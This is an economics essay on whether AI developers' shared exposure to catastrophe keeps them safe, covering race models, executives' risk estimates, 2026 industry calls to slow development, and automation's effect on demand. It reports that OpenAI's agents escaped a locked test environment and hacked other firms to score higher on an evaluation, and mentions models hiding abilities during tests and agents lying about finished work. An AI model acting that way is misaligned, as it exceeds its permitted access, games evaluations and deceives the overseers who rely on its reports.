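People don't always compare averages in this way. Someone who already has several billion dollars may not accept a 10 per cent risk of death for another billion, and high risks probably frighten rich people more than my arithmetic implies. But people also risk their lives for things other than money. About 1 in 100 people who try to climb Mount Everest die, and climbers pay tens of thousands of dollars to go. Being the first to build a superhuman AI might appeal to someone in much the same way.

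AI leaders have kept developing AI while saying that the danger is real. Häggström points out that they can't claim to be unaware of it. Sam Altman of OpenAI has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and in 2023 Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the risk at 10 to 25 per cent. Both men signed an open letter about the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026, warning that the leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and that one of his colleagues put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10 per cent.

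These estimates are for AI as a whole, so nobody was claiming that the next model had a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. Some of the leaders may also not quite believe their own numbers. Häggström suggests several reasons for their behaviour, including a belief that somebody else would build the technology anyway and a confident company culture of "we can handle it", which sounds a lot like the culture at banks before the 2008 financial crisis.

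Some developers may think the risk is worth taking for everyone. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that he would accept a 2 per cent chance of extinction from AI because AI might save us from the many other dangers we face. Jones found in earlier work that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also helps people live longer. An AI executive who believes this might make the same choice even if he owned no shares, because his disagreement with the public isn't about who gets the money.

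### Disasters that nobody chose

Ignorance alone can cause a disaster. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo on Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Michael Nielsen writes in *Which Future?* (2026) that its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. They had assumed that lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients, would add almost nothing to the blast, but it added a great deal. The fallout gave more than a thousand people serious doses of radiation and caused many deaths, though the exact number is disputed. The crew who set off the bomb had to take shelter in their bunker.

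No company stood to profit from a bigger explosion, and the crew shared the danger. Neither fact helped, because the physics was wrong. More concern for the islanders would not have corrected the error either, though it might have led to a much wider safety zone.

Fear for one's own life does give people a reason to check for danger. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some of the physicists wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them concluded that this was very unlikely, but their report, dated 1946, still called further work "highly desirable". The test had gone ahead anyway. Häggström compares this with OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources without human help. OpenAI released the model, although the report also called for further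 research on the risks.

The right remedy depends on whether companies take the risk because they don't understand it or because the harm would fall on outsiders. If companies already know the odds and accept them because outsiders would bear the harm, more research won't deter them. A government could instead tax AI development, or regulate it to similar effect, unless the benefits to outsiders are greater than the harm. If companies don't understand the risk, the government would do better to fund research into what AI is likely to do, because a fine for causing a disaster won't deter a company that sincerely expects none.

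In practice the two problems make each other worse. The company in the earlier example is worth $1 trillion, stands to gain $50 billion, and could do $100 trillion of harm to the world. If the chance of disaster is 1 per cent, the company will launch without further information, because on average it gains $50 billion and loses $10 billion, for a net gain of $40 billion.

With a perfect safety test, the company would launch only if the product passed, which would happen 99 per cent of the time. It would gain $49.5 billion on average and never lose the trillion, so the test is worth $9.5 billion to the company. The test is worth almost $1 trillion to the world as a whole, because it prevents a 1 per cent chance of a $100 trillion disaster. If the test cost $20 billion, the company would launch without it.

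A company will therefore spend too little on studying the risks, for the same reason it spends too little on safety. This weakens the shared-risk argument considerably. An AI company may not know how dangerous its product is, but part of the reason may be that finding out is worth much less to the company than to everyone else.

Companies can't remove all ignorance by spending more on tests. No perfect test for AI models is available, even for $20 billion. Häggström explains that testers can't try every situation a model will encounter once millions of people are using it, and a sufficiently capable model might hide its abilities during the test. A company that cared about the whole world's losses would face the same problem, although it would have a good reason to wait.

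### What would a careful society pay?

In his paper, Jones models the economy as one representative person who gets all the benefits of AI and suffers all the losses, and asks how much that person should spend to make an existential catastrophe less likely.

Jones roughly estimates that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death would justify spending about 5 per cent of GDP every year for two decades, if the spending worked. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding that risk is worth $100,000, which is more than the $85,000 that the American economy produces per person in a year. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of around 0.3 per cent.

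He then builds a more detailed model. In the main version:

- AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction at the end of ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- Future generations count for nothing.

The best plan in this version is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year on safety for ten years. Because nobody knows the right assumptions, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with varying assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP across these runs. In 33.1 per cent of them it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

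The 15.8 per cent figure seems inconsistent with Jones's assumptions. Ten years of spending at that rate would cost the average American about $134,000. In the model, it would reduce the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The discrepancy seems to arise because the March 2025 draft measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of a life in single years of income, which makes safety look ten times cheaper than it is. With the units matched, the best amount to spend is nothing against a 1 per cent risk and 15.8 per cent of GDP against a 10 per cent risk.

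That is still an important result for anyone who believes the higher estimates. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose average estimate of the existential risk from AI was above 10 per cent. His rough calculation also still holds as an upper limit on what people should be willing to pay. At $100,000 each, 340 million Americans should be willing to pay up to $34 trillion to eliminate a 1 per cent risk. If it considered only its own value, a company worth $1 trillion would pay up to $10 billion. Jones writes that there are "huge externalities" to what the AI companies do, and that without intervention the outcome is almost certainly inefficient.

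Governments don't spend anything like these sums either. Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a published discussion of Jones's paper, agrees that society should invest much more in reducing the danger but doubts that it will. She cites the example of asteroids, since a large one could end civilisation and, as with AI, a country that pays to prevent the disaster also protects every other country. Covid was different because people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first.

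In 2005 Congress told NASA to find at least 90 per cent of nearby asteroids 140 metres or more across by 2020, but at first gave it very little money to do so. Serious work on deflecting asteroids began in 2015, and in 2022 NASA changed the path of a harmless one by crashing a spacecraft into it. Chevalier generously puts the total cost at $3 billion. She guesses that the programme halved the risk of an asteroid devastating the United States, which cut the chance over ten years by about 12 in a million. Across 340 million people, that saves about 4,000 lives on average, at roughly $0.75 million each. The equivalent figure in Jones's model is $7.5 million.

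Saving lives for a tenth of the usual price shows that NASA's programme was underfunded only if more money would have saved more lives at a similar price. Chevalier acknowledges that she is assuming something like this, and her estimate of how much the programme reduced the risk is also a guess. But the slow start and the unfunded order from Congress suggest that she is right, and other countries have done even less. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and the rest of the world spends almost nothing.

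Voters don't seem to be the obstacle. In a 2023 survey cited by Chevalier, only 9 per cent of American adults thought NASA should not defend the Earth against asteroids. She suggests people find it hard to judge whether a government is spending enough on a very unlikely disaster, and that each country is tempted to let others pay. Andrew Leigh, a minister in the Australian government, gave similar reasons in a May speech (Australian Treasury 2026), and added that much of the loss from extinction would fall on generations who can't vote yet.

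No industry makes money from asteroid strikes, so the profit motive can't explain why governments have spent so little on preventing them. Efforts to reduce the risks of AI face the same difficulties, and some countries may also want AI's economic benefits badly enough to take risks that others are paying to reduce. Chevalier notes that, as of September 2025, Congress and the president had kept up spending on planetary defence in their 2026 budgets while cutting spending on the risks of AI.

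## Does competition push AI companies to accept more risk than they want?

A company that launches a dangerous product because it expects to gain more than it loses is taking as much risk as it wants. Competition can push it to take more. In the 1960s, most professional ice hockey players in North America played without helmets, though many of them thought this was foolish. A helmet can narrow a player's view, and players didn't want to miss a pass or look timid. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote about them in 1973, citing a player who said he would wear a helmet if the league made everyone do it.

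If AI companies are in the same position, they may be taking risks that none of them would choose. Needing living customers wouldn't prevent this, just as wanting to avoid head injuries didn't get the players to wear helmets.

### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how bad such a race could get. Their model has n teams, all trying to build the first very powerful AI:

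1. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. Every precaution therefore costs some speed.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

In the model, a team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if anybody's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Armstrong and his co-authors call e enmity, and it measures how much a team minds losing. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and thinks losing is as bad as a disaster if e is 1. The model already includes the main premise of the shared-risk argument, that a disaster hits every team equally.

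Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same safety s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so it gains εse/μ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε for nothing. That costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, which happens at

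s = μ / (en)

or at complete safety if μ is at least en. At that point no team can do better by changing its own choice alone, which is what economists call a Nash equilibrium.

With five teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, safety settles at 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Each team has an 8 per cent chance of owning a working AI, compared with 20 per cent if all five had taken every precaution. They would therefore all sign an agreement to be safe, but each would then have a reason to break it.

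Having fewer teams or less enmity between them would reduce the risk. With two teams, the same formula gives complete safety. With five teams, reducing enmity to e = 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster to 20 per cent.

Knowing more about the race makes things worse in this model. For μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
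| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak makes up for it by cutting safety. When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and has safety level s. To overtake it, the second team must be less safe by at least Δ, and it will accept that unless Δ is at least s × e, where e is the enmity between the teams. The leader can therefore stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than Δ/e, which allows every precaution when its lead is long but hardly any when a rival is close behind.

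Adding teams doesn't always increase the danger. When each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more for winning than cutting corners on safety, having more teams makes a weak, reckless team less likely to win.

These percentages come from invented inputs, and the most doubtful is e. With five teams and μ = 2, every team takes every precaution once e is 0.4 or less. Few people would say that watching a competitor succeed is even half as bad as a catastrophe that kills them. But a company that counts only money can't lose more in a catastrophe than it would in a bankruptcy. So e may be close to 1 for the company and far lower for the people who work there, and the result depends heavily on which of them makes the decision.

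Fear of falling behind seems to make people take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Appetite for risk alone could not explain the unsafe choices, which also depended on early habits, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind. The participants had much less to gain or lose than chief executives do.

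### When rivals can react

Teams in the 2013 model choose their level of safety once, and then the race is over. Real AI companies release new models every few months and watch each other closely. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. In their model, safety research advances at its own steady pace. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

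Suppose a year of racing raises a company's own profits by about 65 per cent and cuts its rival's by about a third. If both race, both companies' profits grow by about 10 per cent a year. If both slow down to the pace of safety research, which is half as fast, their profits grow by about 5 per cent and there is no danger. Suppose also that the yearly chance of disaster is the same however far ahead of safety research they get. On these numbers, Fudenberg and Koh's results are:

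- If the chance of disaster is below about 5 per cent a year, no permanent slowdown can hold.
- Between about 5 and 22 per cent, a race can last and so can a slowdown. Both companies would earn more if both slowed, but neither gains by slowing down against a rival that never will.
- Above about 22 per cent, an endless race is no longer stable, because even a company with a reckless rival does better by holding back for a while.

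The hockey players are in the middle range. In the lowest range, competition doesn't push companies to take more risk than they want. Two companies that run a 4 per cent chance of disaster every year would turn down an agreement to slow down, because they count only their own lost profits and the risk suits them both. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that also cared about everyone else's losses would find it easier to hold back.

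The two models differ on whether secrecy reduces risk. In the 2013 model, a team that learns a rival is close can respond only by cutting its own safety, so it is safer for teams not to know. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can also start racing to punish a rival that breaks a slowdown, but only if they can see that it has. They may not notice, because AI companies use new models internally before releasing them. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, if the danger is 6 per cent a year and the companies discount the future at 12 per cent, a slowdown collapses once a company can hide its progress for more than about eight months. Their model seems closer to the AI industry, and in it inspections are more useful than ignorance.

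### Half a percentage point

Suppose a company's rivals will create a 4 per cent risk of catastrophe whatever the company does, and joining them would add half a percentage point. The company is worth $1 trillion and would lose $400 billion of that by falling behind. Its incremental risk, the danger it adds to what its rivals would create anyway, costs it 0.5 per cent of $1 trillion, or $5 billion on average. That is much less than the $400 billion it would lose by falling behind, so it joins.

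The company would join even if joining were far more dangerous. Staying out gives it a 96 per cent chance of keeping $600 billion, which is worth $576 billion on average. Joining is worth more on average unless it raises the total risk above 42 per cent.

If a catastrophe would cost the world $100 trillion, half a percentage point of risk has an expected cost of $500 billion. Much of the $400 billion that the company saves is money its rivals would otherwise have earned.

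The rivals' 4 per cent risk may have built up in the same way, with eight companies each doing this calculation and adding half a percentage point. All nine now face a 4.5 per cent risk, which costs each company $45 billion on average if each is worth $1 trillion. Each has $400 billion at stake only because the others keep going. If all nine held back together, none would fall behind and each would save the $45 billion, minus whatever it lost through the delay, but no company can achieve that alone.

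*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race to build AI with general human abilities in which the shared catastrophe cancels out of each racer's decision, so making the catastrophe worse would slow nobody down. This kind of reasoning assumes that rivals will do the same thing whatever you do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that assumption and argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If joining provokes the others into adding another full point of risk, the company's incremental risk is 1.5 points, which costs it $15 billion. The company still joins, even though the extra risk makes a big difference to the world.

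### What the executives say

Elon Musk has given almost exactly this reason for building AI, which he once warned was far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In June 2025 he said he had dragged his feet for years, then realised that AI was happening whether he took part or not. "I'd rather be a participant," he said, in remarks quoted in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

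Other leaders have estimated the risk. Dario Amodei put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". A former head of OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI said more than 10 and less than 90 per cent. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, compared the risks of AI to climate change in October 2023 but gave no figure. *What if we just didn't build AGI* (Sharpe, 2025) includes his statement and several others.

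Ranges as wide as Legg's mostly reflect uncertainty, but even their low ends are extraordinarily high by the standards of other industries. *Making Sense of the Death Race* points out that bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years.

Amodei gives more elaborate reasons for continuing than Musk does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that stopping would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would give up great benefits. He believes that safe AI is possible, and says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. He also thinks that a careful company at the front makes the whole industry more careful, which would mean that Anthropic's participation lowers the total risk.

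He could be right, but that is a convenient belief for a founder, and it can't be true of every founder. In most versions of the 2013 model, each new team makes the race more dangerous, no matter how worried its founders were about the existing teams.

*Making Sense of the Death Race* argues that game theory explains only part of this behaviour, and puts more weight on optimism and on a culture where double-digit odds of disaster have come to seem normal. It notes that AI researchers now often say China will build the technology if they don't, which isn't what they said when OpenAI began. Because they started giving this reason years after the decision to build the technology, it probably didn't cause that decision. It may still be a good reason to continue, and the pressure from rivals is certainly stronger now than in 2015.

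### A test for being trapped

Sharpe argued in a May 2025 essay that humanity could choose not to build general AI for now. He wrote that pausing looks like "economic suicide" to a company, and that nobody wants to urge caution while others surge ahead. Two readers debated in the comments how much of the danger comes from competition.

The first reader argued that a company counts only the risk it adds, rather than the whole danger it helps to create, while being slightly ahead or behind can make the difference between huge profits and bankruptcy. The reader thought that if most AI leaders who believe in the technology had no commercial or foreign rivals, they would like a year or two for safety testing as they approached very powerful systems. But the reader didn't think they would want a permanent ban, because they expect the technology to do more good than harm.

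The second reader agreed that competition speeds up AI development, but doubted that the best pace for society was much slower than the actual one. One reason was the shared-risk argument. Another was that some political forces slow AI down too much, because a politician who restricts it gets the credit while the whole world shares the harm from the delay.

As a test, this reader suggested that companies that wanted everyone to slow down, but felt unable to do so alone, would race ahead while lobbying for rules to slow the whole industry. As far as the reader knew in 2025, no AI company was doing this, which suggested that they didn't much want to slow down.

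It is a good test because companies can pass it without making unusual sacrifices. A hockey player who voted for a helmet rule but played without one until the rule passed wouldn't be a hypocrite. But silence is weaker evidence than the second reader thought. A company might stay silent because it wants to race or because it expects to lose the vote.

### The companies ask for a speed limit

The lobbying started in 2026. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, including the AI firm Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman said soon afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

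A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. On the first evening, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's, according to a count in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

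The letter's signers made a modest request for tools to slow AI down if that ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter also came from employees rather than from the companies themselves, although some of the signers run a company.

Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models become more capable, and proposed three steps:

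1. Every frontier AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.
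3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies, which rarely agree, all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

On 30 November Amodei set out principles for a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place evaluators inside the companies, and limit the use of AI to build better AI. His proposals included a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next, and a government power to block dangerous training or releases. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed its own next model by six weeks (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

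*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that Amodei's call for regulation got a chilly reception outside Anthropic. The next day, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had joined Anthropic in asking for strict limits.

In September, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his AI czar, told the companies to slow down by themselves and stop asking for anything in return. He wanted product liability to discipline them instead of a system of official approval (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). In response to the November plan, he accused Amodei of "regulatory capture" (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). Regulatory capture means that rules or regulators serve the regulated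 industry, or some firms in it, more than the public.

### Restraint or positioning?

Sacks's advice to slow down alone is a fair challenge to anyone who claims to be frightened. Anthropic's answer, quoted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on Amodei's September essay, was that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. The race models support this answer when rivals are close behind and would race regardless. It is weaker for a company with a long lead, which could slow down somewhat and still be first.

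Anthropic may have had such a lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was ahead and preparing to go public. A leading company has an obvious interest in a rule that slows everyone down. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested more bluntly that the companies might want regulation to block new competitors.

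Different parts of Amodei's plan would hurt different companies. Its audits and resident evaluators would favour incumbents, because they cost roughly the same whatever a company's size. If they came to $50 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but a start-up might not survive it. The advantage is smaller than it seems, though, because a company training frontier models has usually spent billions already.

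The waiting period is harder to explain as a plot against newcomers. It would hurt the leader most, because the leader's newest model is the best at building the next one. On the other hand, if every company waits 90 days at the same stage, their ranking stays the same.

Karpf and Amodei also explain the timing differently. Karpf attributes it to Anthropic being about to sell shares. Amodei says slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of strong ones. He says he changed his mind in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei's change of mind is what one would expect from Fudenberg and Koh's model. In the model, companies that think the danger is small want to race, so they don't lobby for limits. Once they think the danger has passed the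 first threshold, they want everyone to slow down but still won't do it alone.

I think it was probably both. A company trapped in a race and a company protecting its lead would both want a rule that restrains their rivals, so the lobbying test can't distinguish between them. The test does count against the second reader's claim that AI companies don't want collective restraint. But an executive gives up nothing by praising someone else's essay, and none of the companies had yet lived under the limits they requested. Better evidence would be a company that supported a binding law after learning that it would lose first place as a result, or that spent its lobbying money on the same rules it praised in public.

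Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, but he rejects stopping altogether. The first reader had predicted both positions in 2025. If Amodei means what he says, competition has pushed his company to move a year or two faster than it would like. We can't infer from this what pace would be best for people who don't own shares in the company.

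### Customers, reputations and governments

Some commercial pressure favours safety. The 2013 model assumes that every precaution slows a team down, but a bank that lets an AI agent move money will pay extra for one that doesn't invent account numbers. Suppose customer demand for safety offsets half of the speed a team loses by taking precautions. Cutting safety then gains a team only half as much speed, so the equilibrium level of safety doubles. With five teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, the chance of disaster falls from 60 to 20 per cent. If demand offset 60 per cent of the lost speed, every team would take every precaution.

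Pressure from customers, like the threat of lawsuits, does more to prevent everyday faults than rare disasters, because customers pay for safety that they can see and that protects them. An agent that lies about having finished its work annoys the people who bought it, so the company has a good commercial reason to fix the lying, which may also be an early sign of misalignment. But if a model serves a million customers perfectly and helps one of them make a pathogen, the others have no reason to complain until the harm is done.

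A company's reputation matters to its employees as well as its customers. Amodei writes that when new recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and considers it a powerful way to counteract the race to the bottom, which he agrees is very real. He is describing his own company's strategy, so his account deserves some skepticism. The mechanism is still plausible, because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers who can choose where they work. It works best for practices that outsiders can check, such as publishing a risk report, and less well for those they can't easily check, such as how long a company really spends on testing before a launch.

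A race doesn't require a profit motive. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, but it built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and a huge secret biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. OpenAI was a non-profit when it entered the AI race in 2015. In China, the state sets many of the AI industry's priorities and directs some of the investment, partly to gain military strength and national prestige. If AI companies were abolished, governments might well race each other instead.

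Still, governments weigh other things against speed. A government may welcome the growth and military power that AI brings, but it also has to worry about mass unemployment and angry voters, which companies can mostly leave to others. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest alone could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. States could have led the development of general AI, but in the United States companies did, with money from investors.

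## Could a company or its leaders gain from a catastrophe?

Companies in a race gain by moving faster, but they would all still lose from a catastrophe. The Underpants Gnome problem would be an even weaker objection if someone could profit from the catastrophe itself, or at least lose nothing from it. This could happen if companies no longer needed human workers and customers, if their leaders wanted power more than sales, or if some people in the industry were content for AI to replace humanity.

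### Firing the customers

In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. If he is right, companies will be laying off each other's customers. A car maker that replaces a thousand workers with AI saves their wages and loses perhaps a few dozen car sales. Other car makers, supermarkets and landlords lose the rest of what those workers used to spend.

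In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) asked whether firms that could see this coming would stop. In their model, several identical firms share a market equally, and each decides how many of its jobs to give to AI. The dollar amounts below are invented, but their proportions come from the paper. A worker earns $50,000, and an AI can do her job for $15,000.

1. The firm saves $35,000 a year by replacing her.
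2. She recovers 30 per cent of her lost pay through a new job or government support, so her income falls by $35,000.
3. She used to spend half her income on what these firms sell, so together they lose $17,500 of sales.
4. If there are seven firms, the one that replaced her loses only $2,500 of those sales.

The firm therefore gains $32,500 by replacing her, before the cost of fitting AI into the job. Suppose this cost rises steadily from zero for the easiest job to $50,000 for the hardest. Each firm will automate 65 per cent of its jobs, stopping where the cost reaches $32,500. If all seven firms decided together, they would count the full $17,500 of lost sales and stop at 35 per cent.

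Firms that know all this would still replace her, because doing so adds $32,500 to a firm's profit whatever its rivals do. More competition makes the problem worse, since each firm then bears a smaller share of the lost sales. A monopolist would bear all of them, so it would stop at 35 per cent. A basic income for everyone would raise sales but wouldn't change the decision, because a firm would receive the same extra sales however many people it replaced. In the model, a tax of $15,000 on each automated job, equal to the sales that rivals lose, does work.

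On these numbers, the firms still end up richer than if AI had never arrived, while the workers suffer most of the harm. Profit rises by about $800 a year for each job the firm started with, but the firms waste most of the possible gain, which was about $3,100 a year per job.

The gain turns into a loss if AI costs $20,000 instead of $15,000. Each firm would then automate 55 per cent of its jobs, and its profit would fall by about $700 a year for each job it started with. If the AI cost nothing, profit would rise by about $8,300. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, very cheap AI can be good for the owners as a group even while it ruins the workers, although they warn of firms automating their way to "boundless productivity and zero demand".

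### Prices, new jobs and the American figures

Many economists think this kind of story stops too early. In February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini published an essay imagining an economic crisis in 2028, with unemployment above 10 per cent and a spiral of layoffs and falling spending that had "no natural brake". In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) replied that prices are the brake. He explains that AI makes services cheaper, which leaves customers with money to spend on other things, and somebody has to provide those things. Every dollar of output is also income to someone, so whatever doesn't go to workers goes to owners, who spend or invest it.

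The trading firm Citadel Securities made a similar case, according to Fortune (2026), though the firm has an obvious interest in keeping investors calm. In *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* (Noahpinion), the economist Noah Smith said he thought an AI-driven crash was unlikely and that governments would know how to deal with one.

Albrecht's point about owners weakens the layoff trap but doesn't remove it. The main version of the model assumes that owners spend none of their profits on what the firms sell. If they spent half, each firm would automate about 61 per cent of its jobs instead of 65, using the numbers above. That is still far more than the 35 per cent that would be best for the firms as a group.

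Albrecht's argument about jobs has limits too. Suppose that AI is 100 times better than people at coding and ten times better at caring for patients. An hour of AI time can then replace 100 hours of human coding but only ten hours of human care, so it makes sense to use the AI for coding and leave the caring to people. This principle, which economists call comparative advantage, guarantees that people will be the cheaper choice for some work, but not that the work will pay enough to live on. A human carer can charge up to $50 an hour if AI time is scarce and costs $500 an hour, but only 50 cents if AI time costs $5. Albrecht accepts that wages may fall and sees this as the way people stay competitive. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a labour market can correct itself like this "only by impoverishing its workforce".

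New work may also go to machines. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulated a labour market in which AI workers cost 70 per cent of a human wage. Firms grew from 250 positions to 312, and 94 per cent of the people they dismissed found another job at some point. Unemployment still rose by 4.1 percentage points, because AI workers applied for openings several times as often as people did and ended up with more than a third of all jobs.

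So far, the American figures fit the economists' reply better than the trap. Unemployment was only 4.0 per cent in November 2026, as Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. But the number of jobs fell by 6,000 that month, and the rate improved only because people left the labour force.

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs since May 2023 that companies have blamed on AI, including about 1,200 in October (Wilkins 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). The total is about one American worker in 770 over three and a half years. Goldman also attributes 319,000 new construction jobs to the building of data centres (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*).

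The layoff count could be too high or too low. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the count leaves out people they never hired. Goldman sees the clearest damage in marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology, where young workers are having a particularly hard time.

Goldman's economists also think AI could displace one worker in 11, about 70 times the layoffs counted so far, and that companies will probably wait for a recession to make the cuts, as they did with earlier automation (Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, 2026). Other economists disagree about whether AI will increase or reduce the number of jobs. In a *Wall Street Journal* survey of 16 leading economists, mentioned in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), eight expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected gains.

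Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that displacement has not yet reached the scale their model requires. They suggest watching for mass layoffs that coincide with falling profits, because cheaper production normally raises profits.

Individual firms already gain from replacing workers. A collapse in demand would require much faster layoffs, along with owners and governments that failed to put the money back into circulation. The resulting depression would become a global catastrophe only if it led to something like famine, war or the breakdown of government. Nobody in the model profits from the collapse itself. Like the racing AI companies, the firms cause it by taking a private gain and leaving most of the harm to others.

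### Customers who are not people

Albrecht's best point against the crash is that spending by owners can replace spending by workers. If that is right, companies can manage without most of their human customers, which is a different problem for the Underpants Gnome argument.

A mining company could sell copper to a chip maker, which sells chips to a data centre, which sells the mining company the computing power that runs its robots. All three would have customers and revenue without selling anything to households. Their owners might spend the profits on yachts, or they might prefer more mines and more chips.

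Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the economy serves people fairly well largely because it depends on them as workers and customers. If AI replaced human labour, most people would lose their wages, and then their influence over what companies make.

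In the milder version of the scenario, people live comfortably on investments or government payments while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. In the harsher version, they can't afford necessities, even though the world looks rich. If a data centre can earn a dollar from a unit of electricity, a household has to pay about as much to use that unit for heating. Suppliers of food and medicine might also switch to more profitable machine customers.

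Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, describe how such an economy could grow. Production needs physical action and the information to direct it. As long as some of the thinking requires people, there is a limit to what extra machines can add. If machines can do all of it, output Y becomes roughly proportional to the stock of machines K, and the stock changes each year by

Y − C − δK

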